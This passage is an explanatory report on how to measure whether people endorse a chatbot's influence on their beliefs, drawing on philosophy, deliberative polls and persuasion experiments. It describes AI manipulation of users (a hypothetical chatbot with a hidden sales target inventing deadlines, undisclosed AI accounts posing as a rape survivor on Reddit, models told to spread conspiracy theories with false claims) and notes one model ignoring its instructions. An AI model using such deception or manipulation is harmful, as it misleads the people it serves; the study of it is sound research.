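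This objection is decisive if a company treats imputed consent as permission. The company can't excuse the hidden instruction by showing that most savers would have accepted it, because Ruth never did. But researchers measuring endorsement can treat the hypothetical answer as evidence about what she values without binding her to it, and set it aside if she tells them something different.

Even when people have actually consented, they have often agreed to something vague. Ruth may have accepted terms of service saying that the chatbot's answers "may include promotional content". Those words could cover a labelled advert, an undisclosed sales target or an invented deadline, and she might accept only the advert. Researchers can find out what people accept by describing the influence in increasing detail and recording where they stop agreeing. If Ruth agrees to promotional content but rejects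 an invented deadline, her agreement shouldn't count as consent to the deadline.

People can agree to be persuaded in general and still object to a particular method, as an experiment on Reddit shows. Researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-run accounts post more than a thousand comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts didn't disclose that an AI had written the comments, and some pretended to be people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor. Many users were angry when the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. They had agreed to let strangers try to change their minds, but not to undisclosed AI or invented identities. Their anger came only after the fact, and it doesn't show that anyone regretted a changed opinion. The forum's rules already banned undisclosed AI comments, which is better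 evidence of what users would have said beforehand.

A tactic may still be manipulative even if the person gave specific, informed consent to it. Suppose Ruth has put off investing for ten years and asks a chatbot to make her feel guilty until she opens an account. Her request doesn't change how the guilt works, so it could still be manipulation by Klenk's test. Someone could reply that the guilt might remind her of a good reason she has been ignoring, much as the pictures that scared Ted also showed him real diseases. Either way, she has much less to complain about because she asked for it. A researcher could record the tactic as manipulative and still count her request as strong evidence that she endorses it.

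Ruth's consent should count for less if she can't withdraw it. If she loses her job and wants the chatbot to stop, her earlier request is a poor reason for it to continue. But people with self-control problems sometimes want their earlier decision to override a later one, as Alice did. The betting firm's panic button is a compromise because it locks the account only for a fixed period, after which the gambler can decide again.

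## What would people have concluded with full information?

People can accept or refuse an influence because they have their facts wrong. If Ruth thinks most investment funds go bust within a few years, she will turn down even an honest chatbot's advice about them. If adverts have convinced her that risky funds always recover, she might welcome advice from a chatbot with a sales target. Informed counterfactual judgment is meant to avoid this problem. Under this standard, an influence is acceptable to the extent that it moves people towards what they would conclude if they had the relevant information and time to consider it.

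Suppose savers like Ruth rate her statement at 45, on average, after studying a balanced briefing. The chatbot moved her from 37 to 52. By this standard, it moved her 8 points to the informed view and then 7 points past it.

### Advice from a better-informed self

The standard draws on a philosophical debate about what is good for a person. What people want is an unreliable guide to what is good for them. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. This suggests that what's good for her may be what she would want if she knew everything relevant. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 gives a counterexample. Looking up film times is useful for someone who wants to see a film, but a fully informed version of that person would already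 know the times and have no wish to look them up.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) avoids this by treating the informed self as an adviser. He imagines A+, a version of a person A who has complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their situation, and who reasons flawlessly about how to reach their goals. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, if A+ were about to be in A's position. For example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

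Railton used this device to define a person's good, but it can also be used to judge the chatbot's influence on Ruth. Ruth-Plus would know how the fund has performed, how secure Ruth's job is and how badly Ruth would sleep after a large loss. If Ruth-Plus would want Ruth to take more risk, the chatbot moved her in the right direction, so its influence passes this test even though it was dishonest and served the company's interests.

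The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that our desires determine what is good for us should prefer informed desires to actual ones. We have a reason to change a watch's battery because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no reason to improve it. Sobel replies that ice-cream tasters might cleanse their palates between flavours to find out what each one is really like, without assuming that one of them is the correct favourite. Information about losses could help Ruth in the same way, by showing her what she would be choosing.

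### Can one person know everything?

In a review, Norlin (1995) explains two objections that Connie Rosati (1995) raised to adviser theories. The first is that the adviser may be too unlike the person to speak for them. For example, a blunt person's adviser needs empathy to understand how much the person's remarks hurt their friends, but the blunt person may lack that empathy. The adviser might then want things that the actual person doesn't care about. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate would want it.

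The second objection is that there may be no such adviser. To compare a life of close attention to other people with a life of cheerful insensitivity, the adviser would have to fully appreciate both, but it takes a different sort of person to appreciate each. An adviser adaptable enough to do so would have no settled personality on which to base a preference for one life. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible.

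Sobel had raised four objections of his own in 1994, although he later defended the use of informed desires against Enoch. As the LessWrong post summarises them, the first is that people change, so each person has many informed selves, one for each point in their life, and these may disagree. The second and third concern an adviser who tries out every possible life, forgetting each one before starting the next. When all the memories return, the adviser might be unable to judge those lives fairly, or might go mad. The fourth is that an adviser used to near-perfection might decide that the limited, actual person would be better off dead.

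These objections are most serious for a theory that has to define what is good for someone in every case. The LessWrong post discusses a more practical use, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for advanced AI. He proposed that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, then act on that. The post argues that an imperfect estimate can still be useful. It suggests simulating many versions of a person that have developed in different ways, and letting them vote and bargain. An experimenter could do something similar on a small scale by informing comparable people in several ways and reporting how much their conclusions vary.

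The objections matter little for Ruth's rating of a single statement, because she can learn about a fund's fees without becoming a different person. They matter much more if an AI companion has spent months changing what someone wants from friendship.

Railton noticed two difficulties that affect even simple cases. First, giving people information may change the interests a researcher wants to measure. Second, extrapolating from small changes in belief to full information works only if the order in which people learn things doesn't affect what they finally believe. Researchers can test whether order matters by giving two groups the same briefing in different orders. If savers who read about losses first ended up at 40 and those who read about gains first ended up at 50, there would be no single answer to what Ruth would think if informed.

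### Predicting informed opinion from a quiz

For decades, political scientists have estimated what people would think if they were better informed, without giving them the information. Althaus (2003), in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, describes work that equates people's interests with their "fully informed" or "enlightened" preferences. He quotes a definition from Jane Mansbridge that includes what people would know if they could live out the consequences of each choice before making it.

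*Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach* sets out the usual method. A survey tests people's political knowledge, with questions such as how many senators each state has. It also asks for their policy views and records their income, sex, party and so on. A simple version of the statistical model is

$$\text{support}_i = a + b\,k_i + c\,x_i + d\,k_i x_i$$

where $k_i$ is person $i$'s knowledge score and $x_i$ stands for their background. The last term lets knowledge have a different effect on, say, rich people and poor people. Once the researcher has estimated $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, they replace everyone's $k_i$ with the highest possible score, calculate the support that the model now predicts for each person, and average the results.

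If savers with Ruth's income and background average 37 when they know little about investing and 45 when they know a lot, the model predicts that Ruth would move to 45 if she learned more. But some of the knowledgeable savers may have studied investing because they liked taking risks. If so, teaching Ruth the same facts wouldn't make her resemble them.

The quiz may also test the wrong facts. Martin Gilens (2001) found that specific facts, such as whether crime was rising or how little of the US budget went on foreign aid, affected people's policy views in ways that scores for general political knowledge didn't capture. The effect was greatest among people with the highest general scores, so the people whom the usual method treats as fully informed may be missing facts that would change their minds.

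Even so, *Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) found that the model gave broadly similar estimates to a deliberative poll, which informs people directly. Both sets of estimates came from the same group of people. In both, political awareness strongly affected individuals' preferences, but many of the individual changes cancelled out, so public opinion as a whole shifted substantially on only a minority of issues.

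Individual changes of opinion can cancel out in the total. If information led 20 people in 100 to drop their support for a policy and 18 others to start supporting it, total support would fall by only 2 points, although 38 people had changed sides. A model that predicts the total well could still be poor at predicting what any one of them would think.

### Informing a random half

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing at random who gets the information, as Gilens did in part of his work. The two groups should then be otherwise alike on average, so a difference in their opinions is probably due to the information.

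To judge an AI's influence this way, researchers would need four groups. The averages below are invented.

| | No briefing | Balanced briefing |
|---|---|---|
| **No conversation** | 37 | 45 |
| **Conversation with the chatbot** | 52 | 50 |

The top right cell estimates informed opinion without the chatbot. The bottom right cell shows whether information corrects the chatbot's influence. Here some influence remains, since people who talked to the chatbot and then read the briefing end up 5 points above those who only read it. They might have learned something useful that the briefing left out, or kept an impression that the briefing didn't change.

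The result depends on what the information is about. Many governments have considered requiring labels on AI-written material, and the EU's AI Act requires them in some cases. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a label changes how persuasive a message is. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told a random third that an expert AI model had written it, told another third that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

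On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Most people believed the label they saw (94.6% with the AI label and 89.3% with the human one), but the label made no significant difference to their support, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it. Compared with no label, the AI label changed support by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The AI label may have had a small effect, but it is unlikely to have reduced the shift by as much as a fifth.

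Older people were an exception, responding less to the message when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought a human had (by 3.13 points, p = .044 after correction for multiple tests). The topics may also have made a difference, because the researchers chose issues on which few people had firm opinions. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages, which relied on evidence and expert support, so a reader who learned that an AI wrote one had little reason to reject it. The label might matter more for a message full of personal stories, since an AI has no personal experience to report.

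### Authorship, motive and technique

Ruth could learn several things about the advice she received, and each would give her a reason to reconsider something different.

| What she learns about | Example | What she has reason to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | An AI wrote the advice | Very little, unless AI advice of this kind is often wrong |
| Motive | A company wanted to sell high-risk funds | Claims she can't check, and what the chatbot may have left out |
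| Technique | The chatbot invented a deadline to rush her | Anything she concluded because of the deadline |
| Subject matter | The fund's fees, its past losses and the alternatives | The belief itself |

Gallegos and colleagues tested only the effect of disclosing authorship. The advance notice in *Just the Facts* was closer to disclosing a motive, and the live warnings in the experiment by Smith and colleagues revealed techniques. Only the live warnings detectably reduced the AI's influence. These experiments used different AIs and topics, so we can't tell from them how much more effective one kind of information is than another. But even if labels don't reduce persuasion, people might still reject their new beliefs if they knew everything relevant about how they formed them.

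Knowing all about the chatbot also wouldn't tell Ruth whether the fund is a good investment. To judge that, she needs the information in the last row and time to think about it.

### Using deliberative polls as a benchmark

Deliberative polls provide both. In this method, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the survey again.

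The political scientist Arthur Lupia has argued that people can use simple cues to reach the opinions they would hold if they knew more. *Fishkin and Luskin reply to Lupia* argues that the results of deliberative polls contradict him. Sturgis's comparison supports Fishkin and Luskin on individuals' opinions, but it fits Lupia's view better on total opinion, which changed little on most issues.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four deliberative polls of Americans as a standard for judging AI influence. The polls, held between 2019 and 2023, each had 393 to 962 participants and together covered 65 proposals on 12 topics, including tax, energy, voting and how chatbots should behave. Hewitt and colleagues then recruited 4,088 other Americans, asked each for their views on one topic, and assigned them at random to one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude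 Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model. The rest, a control group, talked to it about travel. Afterwards, everyone gave their views again.

The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. People who discussed their topic spent about 10 minutes on it, and 44% of them said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots, counting moves in either direction.

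Hewitt and colleagues calculated the average change on each proposal and compared it with the change in the earlier poll. Proposals that gained support after deliberation also tended to gain it after conversations with AI. The association was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = .02) and the chatbot questions (p = .01). They found no evidence of it in the control group (p = .46 and p = .26), so chatting with an AI, or answering the same questions twice, probably doesn't explain the result. However, the control group was about a third as large, so a weak association would have been harder to detect there. The p-values also don't measure how closely the changes matched.

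The benchmark found almost no difference in how the models changed people's views, but people liked some models more than others. Participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the other models on most of these qualities. Someone who used these ratings to compare the models' influence would have greatly overestimated the differences.

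Disagreement fell in the deliberative polls but not after conversations with AI. The standard deviation of people's answers, a measure of their spread, fell by 0.13 in the polls. After the AI conversations, it rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The rise was statistically significant on its own (p < .01) but not in comparison with the control group (p = .07), so discussing the topics may not have caused it. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the AI conversations (+0.03, p = .71).

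Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, although their data can't confirm this. Another possible explanation is that people in a deliberative poll have to listen to questions they would never have asked, while chatbot users mostly choose their own.

### Why a matching average isn't endorsement

Two kinds of influence can change a group's average opinion by the same amount but move individuals in opposite directions. Suppose half of a group opposes a proposal and rates it 2, and the other half supports it and rates it 8. After deliberation, the opponents move up to 4 and the supporters down to 7. After talking to a chatbot, the opponents move down to 1 and the supporters up to 10. The average rises from 5 to 5.5 in both cases, but the chatbot has moved every opponent away from the view that deliberation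 would have led them to.

The real results were probably less extreme than this. The changes after AI conversations still matched those in the polls when Hewitt and colleagues looked separately at groups with different party loyalties or initial views. But people within each group also moved in different directions, and no participant both talked with an AI and took part in a deliberative poll on the same topic. It's therefore impossible to tell whether a particular person ended up closer to their own informed opinion.

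The benchmark is also better at checking which way a chatbot moves people's views than how far it moves them. If one chatbot moved people exactly as far as deliberation did on every proposal, and another moved them twice as far, both would correlate perfectly with the polls. But the second would leave people well past the informed view, roughly where Ruth is.

Hewitt and colleagues describe the benchmark as procedural, because people can accept deliberation as a fair process without agreeing on which way opinion should move. But the comparison uses only people's final opinions, so a chatbot that invented statistics could score well if they happened to favour the same proposals as the experts' evidence. The researchers acknowledge that AI may change beliefs by quite different means from deliberation, and advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

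Hewitt and colleagues also accept that deliberative polls aren't a perfect standard. Somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is entirely free of bias. The method comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are from the US. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. An AI might sometimes do better than a poll, for instance by giving people an important fact that the briefing omitted. The researchers therefore recommend investigating large differences one at a time, and being especially suspicious of any that benefit the company that made the model.

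To learn about individuals, researchers could give the poll's briefing materials to people who have already talked to a chatbot, then ask them to rate the belief again and explain any change. If Ruth dropped from 52 to 45 and said she hadn't known about the fund's fees, she would have rejected 7 points of her 15-point shift for a stated reason. She could then say whether she was glad about the other 8.

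## Can outsiders judge an influence they did not experience?

If Ruth says she is glad about those 8 points, the chatbot may have shaped that answer too. A third-party assessor has no purchase to defend and can read the whole transcript, including the parts Ruth has forgotten, along with the company's instruction if researchers have it. An assessor who compares a thousand transcripts will also notice that the offer Ruth was told closes at midnight closes at midnight for every customer, every day. Automated assessors make this practical on a large scale, as with the Claude conversations in *Who's in Charge?*.

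But a transcript leaves out a lot. It doesn't show that Ruth's father lost his savings, that she has been trying for years to stop dithering about money, or that she laughed at the line about clever people. An assessor who reads a persuasive case for risky funds may also be persuaded by it, and then rate the advice as fair.

How much these gaps matter depends on what researchers ask. An assessor can answer "Did the chatbot invent a deadline?" by checking the text against one outside fact. Answering "Was it acceptable to do that to a customer?" requires a moral standard. To answer "Would Ruth approve?", the assessor has to predict Ruth's view, and she could prove the prediction wrong. An assessor who is asked only "Was this manipulative?" might answer any of these three questions.

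### Do assessors find the same tactics?

The usual check on assessors is whether they agree, but the percentage of cases on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose Omar and Lena read the same 100 chatbot replies and mark the ones that contain false urgency.

| | Lena marks it | Lena doesn't mark it |
|---|---|---|
| **Omar marks it** | 18 | 12 |
| **Omar doesn't mark it** | 12 | 58 |

They agree on 76 replies, which sounds good. But each of them marked 30 replies, and if they had done so at random, they would both have marked about 9 (0.3 × 0.3) and both passed over about 49 (0.7 × 0.7). Luck alone would give them 58% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

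$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{0.76 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.43$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. A detector that never marked anything would agree with Omar on 70 replies out of 100, but its kappa would be 0.

Omar and Lena did about as well as the two annotators in Smith and colleagues' pilot, who independently labelled 100 replies and reached kappas of 0.352 to 0.486. Both annotators were researchers on the project, so they presumably knew its list of 17 tactics better than most assessors would. The model-based classifier's agreement with the annotators was barely above chance, with kappas of only 0.010 to 0.106.

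Smith and colleagues abandoned that classifier. Instead, they had the chatbot plan at most one tactic and one hidden incentive before writing each reply, and they took the labels for their warnings from that plan. None of the 12 people who tried an early version rejected a label outright, and several said the labels matched what they had already sensed. However, people may hesitate to contradict a label that the software presents as fact. An outside auditor usually won't have the chatbot's plan, and the plan shows only the intended influence.

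Blatant tactics are much easier to label. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to look for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and false promises. On clear examples, which two to five professors had labelled, the model was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set, built from replies that an earlier version of the model had flagged, it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time.

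Experts also labelled a small number of the hard replies. Their agreement with the model was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and their agreement with lay raters was −0.046, slightly worse than chance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model had captured a more stable idea of the cues than lay people had, but an alpha of 0.15 is weak support for that. The low agreement should also be read in light of the hard set, which contained no obvious negatives, because removing easy cases lowers agreement between almost any raters.

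An assessor who knows that the midnight deadline is false should therefore find it easy to label. "The best time to start was ten years ago" is harder, because it could be pressure or a fair point about compound growth. Researchers could report the two kinds of case separately, since a single accuracy figure depends heavily on how many easy cases they included.

### Does finding a tactic show that it worked?

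Even perfect labels wouldn't show what a tactic did to Ruth. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o apply four published detection methods to their conversations, producing nine scores for things such as truthfulness, fairness and the presence of manipulation. Only a general rating of persuasiveness, from 1 to 5, tracked how far people's beliefs moved. The correlation was 0.137, so the rating accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's rank by size of shift.

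Models did better when Shen and colleagues had them predict the shift itself. Four models were given each conversation and the person's first rating, and predicted the second. Their predicted shifts had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real ones. Some of this advantage may come from the first rating, which the detection methods didn't use. Someone who starts at 95 has little room to rise, whatever the chatbot says. The predictions were off by 14 to 17 points on average, about the size of Ruth's shift. Newer models might do better than these four, the best of which was GPT-4o.

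If outsiders are limited mainly by not knowing the person, telling them about the person should help. Shen and colleagues tested this by adding a profile with demographics and personality scores. The correlation rose from 0.384 to 0.424 for DeepSeek's model and hardly changed for the other three. The profile may have held the wrong information (Ruth's age and extraversion, for example, wouldn't tell anyone about her father), or the conversation may already contain most of what can be predicted.

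Experiments by Akbulut and colleagues also found no simple link between a model's tactics and its success. In conversations about public policy, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other groups or encouraged people to distrust their surroundings. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did afterwards, such as signing a petition or donating money.

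These correlations don't show that guilt backfires. A model might appeal to guilt only after gentler arguments have failed, so guilt could be correlated with failure without causing it. The researchers randomly assigned the model's instructions, but not the individual cues. To measure the effect of guilt, they would have to randomly choose which conversations include it.

Manipulative tactics may still make a difference. Telling the model to use manipulative cues made no significant difference to beliefs in the policy conversations, but it led more people to harden their existing view in the finance task and more people to switch sides in the health task. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had validated their automated judge only on that subject, so we can't tell which tactics, if any, were responsible for the effects in the other two tasks.

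So an assessor who finds an invented deadline in Ruth's transcript has learned something about how the company treated her, and would have learned the same thing if her rating had stayed at 37.

### When do people call an influence manipulative?

Assessors can agree that a tactic is present and still disagree about whether it was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that medical ethicists widely accept that manipulation undermines consent, but agree far less about how to tell whether a given influence is manipulative. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) points out that playing on someone's fears might not count as manipulation if they want to do something dangerous. Most people would probably forgive a chatbot for frightening Ruth if she were about to send her savings to a fraudster.

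Lay people's judgments also depend on who is doing the influencing. In *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018) asked Americans to imagine that someone had swayed their vote in an election for mayor. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the influencer either gave reasons or didn't, and was either a close friend who shared the participant's worldview or an acquaintance whose worldview was unknown. The 403 people in the analysis rated the influence as less manipulative when it came with reasons, and also when it came from the friend. A second story, about a health centre's app that encouraged healthy eating, produced a similar pattern. In a follow-up experiment, sharing a worldview also mattered, so familiarity alone couldn't explain the friend's advantage.

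An assessor can see from a transcript whether a chatbot gave reasons, but not whether Ruth trusts the company to be on her side. This seems to favour Ruth's own judgment, but the hidden instruction may have worked by exploiting her trust, in which case the assessor's suspicion would be the better guide.

Niker and colleagues also asked how welcome the influence would be, and combined the answers with the ratings of how manipulative and objectionable it was into a single idea of "undue" influence. To measure endorsement, it's better to keep these ratings separate. Ratings of how manipulative and how welcome the influence was correlated at −0.55 in the voting story and −0.49 in the healthy eating story. These correlations are fairly strong, but many people could still call an influence manipulative and be fairly happy to have it. So if a panel labels Ruth's chatbot manipulative, that doesn't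 show that she would reject what it did.

People also seem to suspect manipulation in different settings when they think about their own lives. In *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness*, Osman and Bechlivanidis asked one group to judge various settings in general, and two others to judge situations they had experienced. The first group most often suspected hidden manipulation in research and therapy, while the other two most often suspected it in media and marketing. Age, education and political affiliation made no substantial difference, so perspective probably mattered more than who was answering. But exposure may explain part of the difference, since nearly everyone sees adverts and far fewer people have had therapy.

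Assessors' own politics can strongly affect their judgments when the influence has a political aim, as Tannenbaum and colleagues found when they asked people to judge nudges. Researchers could reduce this bias by asking assessors to label the chatbot's tactics before telling them its aim. But they should disclose the aim before asking whether the influence was legitimate, because it matters morally that the chatbot served the company at Ruth's expense. For that question, researchers would do better to recruit assessors with opposing political views and report how much their judgments differ.

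Experts and the public may also disagree. Klenk observes that some studies suggest people are more lenient about manipulation than regulators, and asks how to reconcile the two views. More careful labelling won't settle such a disagreement. If 80% of a panel finds the chatbot's conduct unacceptable, researchers have learned that panel's standards, and another panel could reasonably have different ones.

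### Can outsiders predict what the person would say?

The closest test of this measured satisfaction rather than endorsement. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) studied an Alexa assistant that guided people through recipes and DIY jobs. Users could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. Three annotators then read 100 of the transcripts and rated each on the same scale, trying to take the user's perspective.

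| | Correlation | Agreement on positive or negative | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with each other | 0.70 | 80% | 0.59 |
| Annotators with users | 0.24 | 61% | 0.22 |

The kappas imply that chance would produce about 50% agreement in both rows, so the 61% is only about 11 points above chance. The annotators agreed with one another mostly because they shared a way of reading transcripts, and the users didn't share it. A researcher who had checked only the agreement among annotators would have thought the ratings were reliable.

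Ferreira and colleagues attribute the mismatch to stricter standards among the annotators, who gave an average rating of 2.7, compared with 3.4 for users. But 3.4 appears to be the average for all of the roughly 5,000 rated conversations. The 100 transcripts included 20 at each rating, so the users' average for that sample was 3.0. The annotators were therefore only about 0.3 points stricter, and strictness alone wouldn't rank the conversations so differently.

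Some of the mismatch must be noise, since users may give careless ratings, which no assessor can predict. But even if half the variation in users' ratings were noise, a standard correction for unreliability in both the users' and the annotators' ratings would raise the correlation only from 0.24 to about 0.4. A cruder measure, how far people got through their task, did about as well as the annotators, with a correlation of 0.26 with users' ratings across all the rated conversations.

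Outsiders may also tend to think that other people are easily swayed. In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), W. Phillips Davison proposed that most people exposed to persuasion in the mass media expect it to affect others more than themselves. Monck, in *The Third Person Effect*, quotes one of Davison's examples, a pair of American surveys from 1945. In both, nearly four in five respondents said that the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitudes towards Jews in the United States, but in one, more than half expected other people's attitudes to change.

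The respondents can't have been right both about themselves and about everyone else. Davison wondered whether people overestimate the effect on others or underestimate the effect on themselves. If the former, an assessor who thinks "I would see through this, but she wouldn't" will overestimate how much the chatbot influenced Ruth, and perhaps also how much she would resent it. Davison added that such expectations can lead people to act even when the message has little effect, and that this may help explain the fear of heretical propaganda. An assessor might similarly want to ban a chatbot that had hardly changed anyone's mind. Models don't all overestimate influence. In the predictions that Shen and colleagues collected, GPT-4o underestimated the average rise in belief, predicting 2.0 points when the actual rise was 3.3, while Gemini 2.0 Flash overestimated it at 5.5.

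In a proper test, outsiders would predict endorsement itself. Researchers could debrief people like Ruth, ask whether they approve of the belief and of how they came to hold it, and keep the answers from the assessors. Some assessors would get only the transcript. Others would also get the hidden instruction, and a third group would get a page the person had written about their finances and goals before the conversation. If that page made the predictions much more accurate, that would show that outsiders mainly lack information, which researchers can supply. If it didn't help, the problem would be harder to fix. Friends or relatives could also make predictions, since they know things about Ruth that she wouldn't think to write down.

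The researchers would have to compare the assessors' accuracy with that of a simple guess. If 70% of people approve after the debrief, an assessor who always answers "approve" will be right 70% of the time, but with a kappa of 0 (no agreement beyond chance). Unless assessors clearly do better than that, researchers should use them to identify blatant tactics and false claims, present the assessors' views on legitimacy as one group's standards, and ask Ruth herself whether she approves.

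## Is it enough that the resulting belief is true?

Even if researchers can't predict whether Ruth would approve of the chatbot's influence, they may be able to check whether her new belief is true. They could then assume that people would endorse a change that moved them towards the truth and reject one that moved them away from it.

Suppose Ruth gives a rating of 70 to the false statement "most investment funds go bust within a few years", and a rating of 30 after talking to the chatbot. Let $T$ be 0 for a false statement and 100 for a true one, and let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be her ratings before and after. Then

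$$\text{movement towards the truth} = |T - b_0| - |T - b_1|$$

Ruth scores 70 − 30 = 40. If the chatbot had made her more confident in the false statement, her score would be negative.

Researchers can calculate this score without asking Ruth what she thinks of the chatbot, so pride, anger and eagerness to please are less of a problem. The score would also remain valid if months of steering had changed her standards, because her standards don't affect how many funds fail. Anyone who doubts the result can check the evidence.

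But the proposal assumes that people want the truth about the matter and don't mind how they come by it. Ruth might prefer not to learn exactly how her father lost his savings. She might also want accurate figures about funds but object if a chatbot lied to her to make her believe them.

Some evidence suggests that people want to be right but can't easily tell when an AI is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with an assistant. When participants got no feedback on their answers, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, and a consistently right one 38%. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the wrong assistant persuaded them only 21% of the time, and the right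 one 67%. They clearly preferred accurate advice once they could identify it, although the whole point of the task was to answer correctly.

### An AI that argued for either side

Costello and colleagues tested how far an AI could move people towards the truth or away from it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-checker classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false and 2% as true, so for nearly everyone a fall in belief was a move towards the truth.

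The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when told to promote the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when told to argue against it. The difference in size between these effects was too small to distinguish from chance. However, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Arguing for the truth may therefore produce large changes of mind more often, even if it is no more persuasive on average.

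Participants rated the misleading version's arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the version that argued against the theory, and said the misleading version gave them more new information. One reason may be that people had chosen theories they found partly credible, which the misleading version supported and the other disputed. A second experiment with the standard GPT-4o produced the same pattern. But in the paper's analysis of all four experiments, an overall rating favoured the AI that argued against conspiracies. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

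In a debrief, people in the misled group then read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment was unsure whether the government uses "chemtrails" (supposed chemical trails from aircraft) to control behaviour. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after the misleading conversation, then fell to 10 after the debrief.

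This looks like good evidence that people don't want to keep beliefs that rest on falsehoods, but part of the 19.2-point drop may be new persuasion. The second conversation also tried to change their minds, and in the same experiment a single conversation against a conspiracy theory lowered belief by 12.1 points without any debrief. Researchers could separate the effect of the correction from that of new persuasion by telling some people only which claims were false, without arguing against the theory itself.

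In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the AI argued for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points with any of the four models, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Yet three of the models raised belief by 16 to 23 points. People may have been less willing to stand behind a belief that an AI had just talked them into. They may also have worried about looking foolish, which could stop someone from sharing a belief they fully endorsed.

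### Facts persuade, whether or not they are true

*Just the Facts* investigated why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Its two experiments, with 2,193 people, changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points in the first experiment. The reduction was about as large when participants thought they were in a debate (11.9) and when the AI's replies were half as long (13.8).

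Belief fell by only 3.8 points when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. It still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories and appeals to empathy, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

Back-and-forth discussion wasn't essential either. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's belief achieved an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. But these experiments could miss moderate differences. In the first, each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect. The version without evidence lacked several things at once, including facts, sources and precise claims, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

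Even if evidence persuades people, an invented fact can persuade them as well as a real one, because they can't check most claims during a conversation. The table shows what happened when Costello and colleagues told different AIs to promote a conspiracy theory.

| AI | Average change in belief | Claims rated false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, almost no safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 22.8% |
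| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 lowered belief because it mostly argued against the theory instead of following its instructions. Among the three models in the fourth experiment that followed their instructions, more false claims didn't mean more persuasion. Claude raised belief about as much as Grok did, but its share of false claims was half as large.

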